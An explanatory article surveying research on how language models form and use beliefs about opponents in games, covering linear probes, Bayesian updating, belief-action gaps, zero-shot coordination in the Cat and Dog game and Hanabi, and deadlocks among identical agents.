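The other two games have opponents that react. In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three language-model players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins. In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word from a list of 16, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. In one game, the secret word was "industrial revolution" and the clues were Factory, Innovation, Steam and Coal.

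### Reading a belief from a model's internal state

A language model converts its prompt into long lists of numbers, which each of its layers transforms in turn. Just before the model produces its letter, the list at the last position in the prompt has to carry whatever will determine the choice. Sobotka and colleagues copied this list, h, from an intermediate layer in 4,000 games, and paired each copy with the opponent's true probability of playing A. They then fitted a *linear probe*, which multiplies the numbers in h by a table of weights W and adds constants b:

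scores = Wh + b.

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Of the games, 65% were used to fit the weights, 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and 20% to test the probe. The model itself did not change. If the probe predicts well in games it was not fitted to, h contains the information in a simple form.

Sobotka and colleagues call the information that the probe recovers an "internal belief". They mean that accurate information about the opponent is available when the model chooses. They leave open whether the model uses it.

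h might hold only a copy of the past moves, leaving the probe to do the inferring. To check this, they fitted the same kind of linear predictor to the raw record of moves and payoffs. It predicted the opponent's probability of playing A almost as well as the probe on Llama did, which is unsurprising because the share of As so far is already a good estimate. But the equilibrium of the game and the opponent's type take more calculation, and on these the predictor stayed near chance while the probe did clearly better. Llama must therefore have already done some of that calculation.

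To get the stated belief, Sobotka and colleagues gave the model the same prompt with a question about the opponent at the end. The internal belief was more accurate than the stated one for the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity, but less accurate for the fifth hidden quantity, the secret word. The researchers could not fit an ordinary probe for the secret word because the candidate words have no order and differ between categories. Instead, they used a cruder method, measuring how closely h lined up with the model's own numerical code for each word.

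The comparison also favours the probe in the other four tasks. The probe was trained on many games labelled with the true answers, while the model answered without such training. Some of the model's disadvantage may come from poor calibration rather than an inability to report what it has inferred.

### Working out a type in several steps

In another set of games, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent and the model must identify which one it faces. The simplest version gives each type's strategy. For example, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. This is the same problem as telling apart the cooperative and selfish partners at the start, with the likelihoods supplied. In a two-step version, each type has one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, so the model must sort the history by colour before comparing it with each type's strategies. In a three-step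 version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs. The model must work out the equilibrium strategy those payoffs imply for each type, estimate the opponent's strategy from its past moves, and find the type that matches.

With one step, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it fell further or levelled off, in some cases close to chance (50%). The accuracy of a more flexible probe fell in the same way, so the decline isn't just a limit of linear probes.

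However, some of the fall may come from weaker evidence. In Sobotka and colleagues' three-step example, one equilibrium strategy is to play A about 51% of the time and the other is to play it about 70% of the time. After 15 moves, a perfect Bayesian observer would pick the right type about 78% of the time. In the one-step example, where the figures are 28% and 63%, it would be right about 92% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks differ in more than the number of steps.

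Sobotka and colleagues also measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type. This rate fell from one step to two, as did the accuracy of the models' beliefs about the type. At three steps, where those beliefs were least accurate, the rate rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may respond directly to the history and the payoffs without identifying a type. But the rise is hard to interpret, because when an opponent mixes its moves as the equilibrium requires, the other player's replies are all equally good. In the printed example, A and B both earn the model about 6.4 points a round against the first type.

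### How far each move shifts the belief

A belief can be accurate on average and still respond badly to new evidence. To test the response, Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. If b_t(z) is the probability given to type z after round t, the observed update between types z and z′ is

log [b_t(z) / b_t(z′)] − log [b_{t−1}(z) / b_{t−1}(z′)].

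The required update is

log [π_z(a_t) / π_z′(a_t)],

where π_z(a_t) is the probability that type z makes the move a_t that the opponent has just made. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms means that pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. With types that play A 28% and 63% of the time, every A should add log(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, to the log-odds of the second type, and every B should subtract 0.67. These amounts are the same in round 2 and round 20.

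The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between observed and required updates over many games. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues introduced it in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). A model that always updated half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1, so judging the size of the updates also requires the slope of observed updates against required ones. A slope of 1 is correct, and a lower slope means the model updates too little.

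Imran and colleagues tested models of up to about 14 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. In one item, the models judged how likely a speaker was to name Jane Austen or Shakespeare as a favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned liking social observers. Larger models generally had higher coefficients, but every model had a slope below 1. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a coefficient of 0.74 and a slope of 0.46.

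Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs about its opponent began much better than this, with a slope of about 1 in the early rounds. The slope fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. At a slope of one half, seeing an A would multiply the odds of the second type by 1.5 instead of the correct 2.25.

One possible explanation is that the models track how often the opponent has played A instead of adding up the evidence for each type. The second move can change that frequency by as much as 1/2 and the twentieth by only 1/20, so a belief that followed the frequency would change less and less, even though each new move is as informative as the first.

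Some of the opponent's moves were also easier to read from Llama's internal state than others. In round 15, a probe learned to read the first and latest moves after about 20 passes through its training data, but needed more passes for the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that a rival could exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end and cheating in the middle. They did not test this, and a move that is easy to read from the internal state may not have much influence on Llama's choice.

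### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues computed the best response to the model's internal belief in each matrix game. Its expected payoff was higher than that of the model's own play in about 95% of games.

That figure overstates the shortfall. A model almost always leaves some probability on the worse action, so the best response will score at least slightly higher whenever the belief points to the better one. The size of the loss is more informative. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, raising its score to about 97.5. The conclusion held when the experimenters counted only the model's most likely action, and also when they used its stated beliefs.

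This is a large belief-action gap, but the belief is only an estimate of how often the opponent plays A, which a simple predictor could make almost as well from the printed record. So the models were failing to use readily available information more than they were ignoring a subtle inference. Part of the loss also has nothing to do with beliefs, because half the games have an action that is better whatever the opponent does.

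Llama's bias toward the letter A partly explains the gap between its internal beliefs and its choices. When A was the best response to its belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was the best response, its probability was much lower and varied widely between games. Llama still favored the letter A when the experimenters listed B first.

*Steering* tests whether the internal belief affects the choice. The experimenters add a multiple of the probe's weights to h as the model runs, which pushes its internal state in the direction the probe decodes as, for example, an opponent that plays A more often. They then check whether the model's choices move toward those it makes when the opponent actually plays that way. In the matrix games, the choices moved this way in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Steering had almost no effect on gpt-oss in poker.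 It also failed in The Chameleon, where the experimenters had to use the cruder measure of the secret word.

The weak effect could mean that the models form a good belief but make little use of it, or that they act on another internal representation that only partly overlaps with the one the probe reads. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a belief-action gap, because in both cases accurate information is available but does not inform the choice. That definition is reasonable, but a developer trying to close the gap would need to know which explanation is correct.

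A simpler remedy is to write the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the letter bias, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. A model told that its opponent plays A 70% of the time still has to multiply that figure by the payoffs and compare the results, and these models could write only the answer.

### Models that reason before answering

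Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models' internal states are not public, so they were tested only on the parts of the study that need just stated beliefs and moves. GPT-5 and Claude, which wrote out their reasoning first, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every task. They did better with two steps than with one, perhaps because a second pair of strategies gave them more evidence. They had almost no letter bias, and their updates still shrank over the rounds, but more slowly.

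GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, still favoured the letter B and did worse as the number of steps increased. But it nearly closed the belief-action gap in the two-action games, where the best response to its own stated belief would have earned more in only 8.5% of cases. When the opponent or the model had three actions to consider, that share rose to 28.1%. The payoff comparison did not include GPT-5 or Claude, so it is unclear how much reasoning reduces the gap.

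Reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct belief. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The opponents included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that moves at random, and tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the experimenters measured which opponent it would name and which move it would make. The model generally settled on an opponent before it settled on a move.

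Against the opponent that always cooperates, reasoning raised the rate of correct identification from 2% to 88%. Against tit-for-tat, the rate stayed near 50%, and the probability of cooperating, the best move, fell from 71% to 35%. In 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model misidentified the opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

The model's own moves had helped create the confusion. It saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat is indistinguishable from an opponent that always defects. The model could tell them apart by cooperating and watching the response, much as Kumar's expert driver creeps forward to make the other car react. Doing so loses one point in that round. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, returning to lasting cooperation has an expected value of about 7 points, compared with about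 3.3 for continuing to defect, given the 70% chance of another round stated in the prompt.

A wrong belief about the opponent does not always lead to a bad move. The model recognised the random opponent only 26% of the time, but it still put 87% probability on defecting, which is the best reply to random play.

Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama inferred its opponent's strategy well but used it poorly. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found what looks like the opposite in GPT-5.4, which was poor at inferring its opponent's belief but good at using it. The game was repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places, against opponents that kept a belief about where the model would go and revised it after every round. GPT-5.4 had to estimate that belief from recorded matches. In one set of matches, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. In another,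 it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate and 96.3% when given the true belief.

The difference in opponents probably explains much of this. A player can detect a fixed rate of playing A by counting, but not a belief that keeps changing in response to the player's own moves. GPT-5.4 could also reason before it answered, which Llama could not. The supplied belief was easy to use because, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, a simple rule usually turned it into the right choice. Their comparison rests on only 54 decisions, and they could not check whether GPT-5.4's internal state contained a better estimate than the one it gave.

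### Comparing models with people

None of these results show how people would have done. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how 411 people and four models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable patterns. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move, and others learned to predict their opponent's moves.

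Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to describe how each group played. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a short computer program to improve its score. A program scored well if it was simple and accurately predicted a group's next moves. They then took the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one and looked at what it kept track of.

The program for people kept a tally of how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept a three-by-three table of how often each move followed each previous one, and the program for GPT 5.1 kept a table with 27 entries. An opponent might usually follow rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It would play each move a third of the time, so a tally wouldn't help predict its next move, but the three-by-three table soon would.

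The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule opponents. People eventually reached similar win rates, so much of the models' advantage came from finding the pattern sooner. No group did much better than chance against the most complex fixed rule. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about behaviour and do not claim that people or models keep such tables. This caution is warranted, especially as the program for people also stores the value of each move given what both players did last, so it does take sequences into account. Labels inferred from moves have a similar weakness. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues trained classifiers on four standard strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and used the classifiers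 to label how models played. If both players cooperate in every round, three of the four strategies produce the same record.

The finding that Gemini tracks opponents in more detail than people do doesn't really conflict with the belief-action gap, because Wang and colleagues compare models with people, while Sobotka and colleagues compare a model's earnings with what it could have earned by acting on its own beliefs. A model can play better than most people and still fail to use much of what it has inferred. The models also differ. Wang and colleagues' strongest players were reasoning models, while Sobotka and colleagues found the largest gaps in older or smaller models that had to answer with a single letter. The most similar models across the two studies were two sizes of gpt-oss, and both studies found weak play.

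Other comparisons show large differences between models. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes play a ten-round game in which players contribute to a common fund. People contribute less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 did better than people, and DeepSeek did worse, at rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5's advantage was clearest against those that reasoned two steps ahead.

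Sohail and colleagues also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee against a program that adapted to their choices. Telling DeepSeek to predict the employer's move before choosing raised its average payoff from 18.0 to 25.1, whereas a similar instruction had changed almost nothing in Yang and colleagues' crossing game. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, but the instruction also changed how it played. It shirked in nearly 99% of rounds without the instruction, which made it easy to anticipate, and in about 60% with it. It probably earned more because it became less predictable.

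## Signals with no agreed meaning: the Cat and Dog game

The Cat and Dog game lasts one round, so players can't learn what each other's moves mean from earlier rounds, as they could in a repeated game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues devised it for programs that learn by trial and error (*Off-Belief Learning*, 2021), and Hayler, Chirra and colleagues gave it to language models (*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, 2026).

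A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. She can quit, which ends the game and earns the pair 1 point. She can remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points but lets Bob see the animal. Or, without losing points, she can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off. Bob then either guesses the animal or quits. A right guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and quitting earns 0.5. The players share every gain and loss, so neither has a reason to deceive the other.

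Using the light would earn the full 10 points if both players used the same code. But there are two possible codes, on for cat or on for dog, and the rules don't favour either.

### When a free signal is worth sending

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and guess correctly, so the pair is sure of −5 + 10 = 5 points. Suppose she uses the light instead and Bob acts on it. If the chance that they share a code is s, the signal is worth

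10s − 10(1 − s) = 20s − 10.

For two strangers with no information to guide them, s is 50% and the signal is worth 0. The signal is worth more than 5 only if s is above 75%.

Bob needs less confidence to guess than Alice needs to signal. Once the light is on, he can quit for 0.5 points, so he should guess if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. If he has no idea what the light means, he should quit, and Alice should have quit earlier for 1 point. If he is 60% sure, he should guess, but Alice still should not have signalled. A code therefore has to be much more than slightly natural before a stranger should use it.

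### Learning rules for strangers

The *learning rules* devised for zero-shot coordination are general methods for training agents. Developers are allowed to agree on a method in advance, but not on what a particular signal will mean.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both strangers pick from the nine at random, they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one they can single out without names or positions, so both should pull it. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, because their training partner is a copy that makes the same choice.

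Their learning rule, *other-play*, trains an agent with a copy for which the interchangeable parts of the game have been shuffled. It looks for the policy π, the full plan of what each player does in each situation, with the highest average score

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where J is the joint score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the plan, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Cat and Dog, φ can swap the two animals. An Alice who uses on for cat then meets a Bob who reads it as dog half the time, so the code averages 0. Removing the wall earns 5 under either labelling, and other-play chooses it.

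Other-play does not always select a single plan. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) consider a lever game with two rounds. Players who match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch, and the two plans score equally under other-play. Developers could agree on a way to break such ties, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that this brings back the arbitrary prior agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. They would let developers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds.

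Hu and colleagues built the Cat and Dog game for *off-belief learning*, a rule under which an agent interprets past moves as if its partner had made them at random, but plans as if everyone will play well from now on. A random Alice would turn the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from the light and quits. If she removes the wall, he sees the animal and guesses correctly. Alice foresees both responses, so she values turning on the light at 0.5, quitting herself at 1, and removing the wall at 5.

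The split between past and future matters because an Alice who only prepared for a random partner would expect Bob to choose blindly even with the wall gone. Removing the wall would then be worth −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, so she would quit. When Hu and colleagues trained ten agents separately under each method, the agents that prepared for a random partner did so. Self-play agents scored 10 in about half of their cross-play pairings and −10 in the rest, while off-belief learners scored 5 in every pairing.

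Developers can repeat the procedure, assuming that the first agent, not a random one, made the past moves. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes a level 1 agent as reading past actions only for their literal content, while agents at later levels may interpret more. For example, a level 2 agent that sees its partner pass up an apparently good move will suspect that the partner knows a reason not to make it.

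### Opposite codes that both seemed natural

Hayler and colleagues told the language models to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. The models received the rules in words and chose one action at a time.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that nothing favoured either code and that removing the wall guaranteed 5 points, but decided that a potential 10 was much better. It turned the light on for cat, reasoning that acting usually goes with the first option and not acting with the second. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it natural for the light to mean dog because turning it on was like an active warning. It guessed dog without considering quitting, and the pair lost 10 points. Gemini had recognised the problem but signalled anyway, so it failed partly because it didn't act on what it knew.

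Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat so consistently that it coordinated well with copies of itself, but most models had no usable code. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. This is called pooling in signalling games, and it means Bob would learn nothing from the light even if he knew exactly how Alice behaved. It probably happens because each request shows the model only one animal, so the model finds a reason for "on" to mean that animal without having to decide what it would do for the other.

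Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, followed the calculated strategy. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they quit when they saw only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did far worse, although it is a much larger model from the same family as Qwen3-14B.

### A copy, a new name and more time to think

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that the partner was an identical instance of the same model. This could help, because a copy with a fixed code would read the light correctly and earn the pair 10 points. But GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and turned the light on for both animals. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo saw a dog, they went from removing the wall more than 95% of the time to about 50%. The models acted as if they had a code that a copy would share, but most of them had no such code.

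Changing the wording altered the models' play even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the light could be red or blue instead of on or off, the GPT models removed the wall more often, which would make sense if they had been reading a meaning into "on". The same change made Qwen3-14B and OLMo remove the wall less often, and Qwen3-14B also quit more often. Qwen3-14B quit more often still when the rules were translated into German, so its good play in the original game depended on the wording. Hayler and colleagues include the translation because two agents may well meet on a website that each reads in a different language.

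More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often convinced itself that a shared convention existed. Hayler and colleagues report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at low, medium and high effort are too uncertain to show a trend. Three newer models removed the wall more often with more effort, to very different degrees:

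| Wall removed, per cent of trials | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.2, but Google's newer models seem to have done better than its older ones. In a smaller test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice in 20 games with four models as Bob and scored exactly 5 in every one, which is possible only by removing the wall.

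### Agents that write their policy as a program

The models described so far are *text agents*, which choose each move on their turn. Hayler and colleagues also tested *code agents*, each of which reads the rules once and writes a program for both players. The experimenters then paired the Alice from one program with the Bob from another.

A program has to state what Alice does for each animal and how Bob responds, so its author is less likely to have Alice turn the light on for both by mistake. Five models averaged 9.75 points when both players came from one program. The average fell to 2.4 when the players came from two programs written in separate attempts by the same model, and to −0.5 when the programs came from different models.

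Programs that Gemini 3 Pro wrote separately always used the same code, and those by GPT-5.2 almost always did. Those by Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used conflicting codes and scored −7.5 on average. These figures come from only three pairs of programs per model. Still, GPT-5.2 apparently had a stable code when it wrote programs, but not when it chose moves one at a time and knew that its partner was a copy.

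Many programs matched the two lists in order. Cat comes before dog, and people usually say "on" before "off", so on meant cat. Other programs treated off as 0 and on as 1, which made off mean cat. A rule based on alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Hayler and colleagues judge that code agents rely on brittle conventions more often than text agents do, but they warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

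### When wording helps and when it creates a rival code

Ordering can also help players coordinate. In a game called Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first plays A, B or C, and the second sees this move before choosing from the same letters. In one version, the players always earn 8 if both play B. The first player can instead use A and C to signal its card, which earns 10 if the second reads the signal correctly and nothing otherwise. Signalling is therefore better on average only if the second player is more than 80% likely to read the signal correctly. There are two equally good codes, but the models mostly chose A for 1 and C for 2. Programs from different models averaged 9.5 when paired, compared with the safe 8 that other-play or off-belief learning would earn.

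The original version of Tiny Hanabi has slightly different payoffs, under which the only code that always earns 10 is A for 2 and C for 1. A learning algorithm that ignores names has no difficulty here. But the models could now reasonably follow either the payoffs or the alphabet. GPT-5.2's program followed the payoffs, while Claude Opus 4.5's followed the alphabet, with the first player using A for 1 and B for 2. Pairs of programs from different models averaged 6.5, less than they would have earned by always playing B.

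Hayler and colleagues examined this conflict more directly with a game in which one lever pays 1.01 and a big red arrow marks a different one. Either lever works if both players choose it. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. The arrow made coordination harder because it added a second focal point to the one the payoffs already supplied.

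Wording helped most in Hint-Guess. A hinter and a guesser each hold cards with a number and a letter, such as 1B. Both players can see both hands, but only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the guesser picks a card. The hint is easy to understand when it matches the target or shares a feature with it. A hint can also work by exclusion. If the guesser holds 1A and 2B and the hinter holds 1A and 3C, showing 3C points to 2B, because the hinter would have shown 1A if the target were 1A.

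Four text agents gave the hint a person would give in every test that required only a match, a similarity or an exclusion. When they had to combine similarity and exclusion, they did so 94% of the time. Each model played 12 games for each kind of hint. The cards in these games resemble one another in ways that both players can see, whereas a light in Cat and Dog does not resemble an animal.

Even so, a guesser could misread an obvious hint by assuming a more elaborate code. One hinter showed 1B to indicate that the target was 1B, but GPT-5.4 guessed 1A because it had devised a code to distinguish as many targets as possible, and in that code 1B meant 1A. Code agents made this kind of mistake far more often. They sorted both hands and matched cards by position, which works only if the other program sorts and matches in the same way.

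A signal can also get its meaning from the payoffs alone. In another game, Bob's lever releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice stands above, sees which it is and can jump. The pair gains a little if it is a trampoline, Alice jumps and Bob pulls the lever. Bob sees only whether she jumps, but since she would not jump toward a tiger, he can infer from a jump that he should pull. Two widely used learning algorithms usually get stuck never jumping and never pulling, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Several language models found the solution by reasoning about both players at once.

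Hayler and colleagues used a small variant of Hanabi to test whether the failures in Cat and Dog carry over to a longer game. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. This variant has three colours, three ranks and a maximum score of 9, and a single wrong play ends the game with a score of 0. Text agents scored well below the 7.7 that a conventionally trained program achieves.

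In one recorded game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a useless second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1, and a newly drawn red 1 that it could safely play. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to draw attention to the new card, but the hint necessarily covered both 1s. GPT-5.2 assumed a cooperative partner would never point to a useless card, so it took both to be playable, played the older one and lost the game. Many human players follow that convention, but Gemini had not agreed to it. Hayler and colleagues found that most failures in this game came from such mismatched assumptions.

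### A shared definition of coordination-friendly play

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text and put it in every agent's prompt. Under their first *coordination-friendly definition*, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To test for this, it should check whether another equivalent signalling convention could replace the one it has in mind, and whether the players could swap the roles it has assumed for them. This is close to a plain-language version of other-play, and it fits Treutlein and colleagues' suggestion that developers share only high-level ideas.

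Putting the definition in the prompt worked completely in Cat and Dog. Four models played in all 16 pairings, five games each, and every pairing averaged exactly 5. Without the definition, the overall average was 3.3. Giving the models worked examples of good coordination from three other games, instead of the definition, raised the average to 4.3, but with so few games the increase may be due to chance. In this game it may be enough for Alice alone to follow the definition, because any sensible Bob can use what he sees once the wall is gone.

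Hayler and colleagues also had two text agents play nine games, each with copies of itself. The definition reduced the rate of serious failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But among the games with fewer failures, Grok's average score clearly rose in only three, and GPT-5.2's rose at all in only two.

The largest losses came in a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, with coloured levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the light. After each round the players learn which lever was correct, so they can see what the last signal meant and keep using it. Bob could quit in the first round for 0.5 and then guess correctly nine times, for a total of 90.5, whereas revealing the lever every time earns 50. Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the definition, but both always revealed the lever and earned exactly 50 when given it. Hayler and colleagues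 classify only totals of 49.5 or below as failures, so 50 counts as a success.

Off-belief learning would have the same defect, since an agent that treats earlier rounds as random discards the convention those rounds created. Hayler and colleagues would rather agents be too cautious than use codes that can fail badly. That preference is sensible for a single meeting but harder to defend over ten rounds, when the players can limit the risk to the first one. Even then, strangers may disagree about how to build a code. For this game, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote programs with three incompatible schemes, one of which used a signal to mean "same as last time".

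An automated search produced a shorter definition. GPT-5.4 repeatedly proposed changes, and the search kept versions that helped separately written programs work together in two training games. The new definition favours actions that remain reasonable "under several plausible partner interpretations". It improved Grok's play as a text agent more than the first definition had, and modestly improved results when programs written by different models played together. Neither definition raised text agents' scores in the small Hanabi variant.

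The first definition worsened performance in Brittle Bridge, where two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. One agent has to go first, but the rules don't specify which. Since the agents could swap any such roles, agents following the definition should avoid assigning them. Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, with each copy waiting for the other to step onto the bridge.

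### When agents must choose differently

Players in Cat and Dog fail because they reason differently, but reasoning alike can also cause failure, as on the bridge, where exactly one agent must go first. If two agents each independently go first with probability p and otherwise wait, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Identical agents that see the same situation and choose deterministically have a p of either 0 or 1, so they never succeed. They need something that distinguishes them, such as chance, a label, an order of moves or a conversation.

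A label helps only if both agents use it the same way. Hayler and colleagues based another task, Narrow Tunnel, on a video of two Waymo cars that each tried to yield to the other at a narrow passage. Two agents start at opposite ends and must swap places, but the middle fits only one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. If Claude's agent heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait. With the directions reversed, both advance and block each other. Off-belief learning offers no guarantee here either, because Hu and colleagues' proof that it leads to a single policy assumes that players take turns.

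*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studies the problem with more agents, using a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. On each turn, a philosopher can grab the left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five grab the left fork at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a *deadlock*.

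When all five philosophers acted at once and could not communicate, they deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Philosophers that chose at random deadlocked only 13% of the time, because they seldom all did the same thing. But random play is not a good strategy overall, because the groups of GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok agents ate about 50% more meals than the random philosophers.

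Letting the philosophers act one after another removed the deadlocks for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama. Each philosopher could see what the previous one had done, so they no longer all faced the same situation. Claude still failed in 60% of episodes and Grok in 25%, mainly because they waited too often and ran out of time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini while keeping moves simultaneous. Telling even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left first ended the deadlocks. Telling philosophers to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing a fork also ended them, but the numbering rule produced far more meals. One round of messages before each move made almost no difference, because if everyone announces "left" at the same time, they need another round to change their plans. Three rounds eliminated deadlocks. With ten philosophers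 instead of five, the deadlock rate fell to 10%, since all ten are less likely to hold exactly one fork each at the same time.

Asking Gemini to think about what the others would do cut the rate from 90% to 5%. A similar instruction had a much smaller effect in Yang and colleagues' crossing game, where the models could reply only with a number. But thinking about the others cannot by itself make identical agents act differently, because each would reach the same conclusion. Something else must have made them diverge, perhaps the randomness in how a model picks its words.

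Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the arrangements around a model, rather than its capability, determine whether it coordinates. The arrangements clearly matter a great deal, but this conclusion is too strong. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had very different deadlock rates under the same arrangements, and the tests of prompts and extra message rounds used only Gemini, with 20 to 30 episodes per condition.

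Agents have even less information in the guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). Each agent in a group names a whole number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and don't know the other guesses or the size of the group. Suppose ten agents all start at 50 and the target is 437. If they all adjust by the same amount, the total is always a multiple of ten and can never reach 437. They have to adjust by different amounts, for example with some agents changing their guesses while others keep theirs.

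Groups of GPT-4.1 agents often managed this, though larger groups found it harder. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half, which is consistent with randomness helping to separate similar agents. In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten in each of three conditions. Giving each agent a different invented personality made the agents' behaviour more distinct, and adding an instruction to think about the others made their roles more stable and complementary. Neither change significantly improved the success rate. Some agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model, could not settle on a number and reasoned in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's confusing feedback.

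## Matching choices and dividing goods without talking: focal points and the Bargaining Table

The players in Cat and Dog had to guess what an arbitrary code meant. Two people who only have to make the same choice need no code, but each has to work out which choice the other will find obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He opened his discussion with a man who loses his wife in a department store without having agreed where to meet, a passage that *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) reproduces. Schelling also asked his students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York. According to the American Economic Association, many of them chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. The station is a focal point because each person can expect the other to think of it, even though it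 is no better for meeting than many other places.

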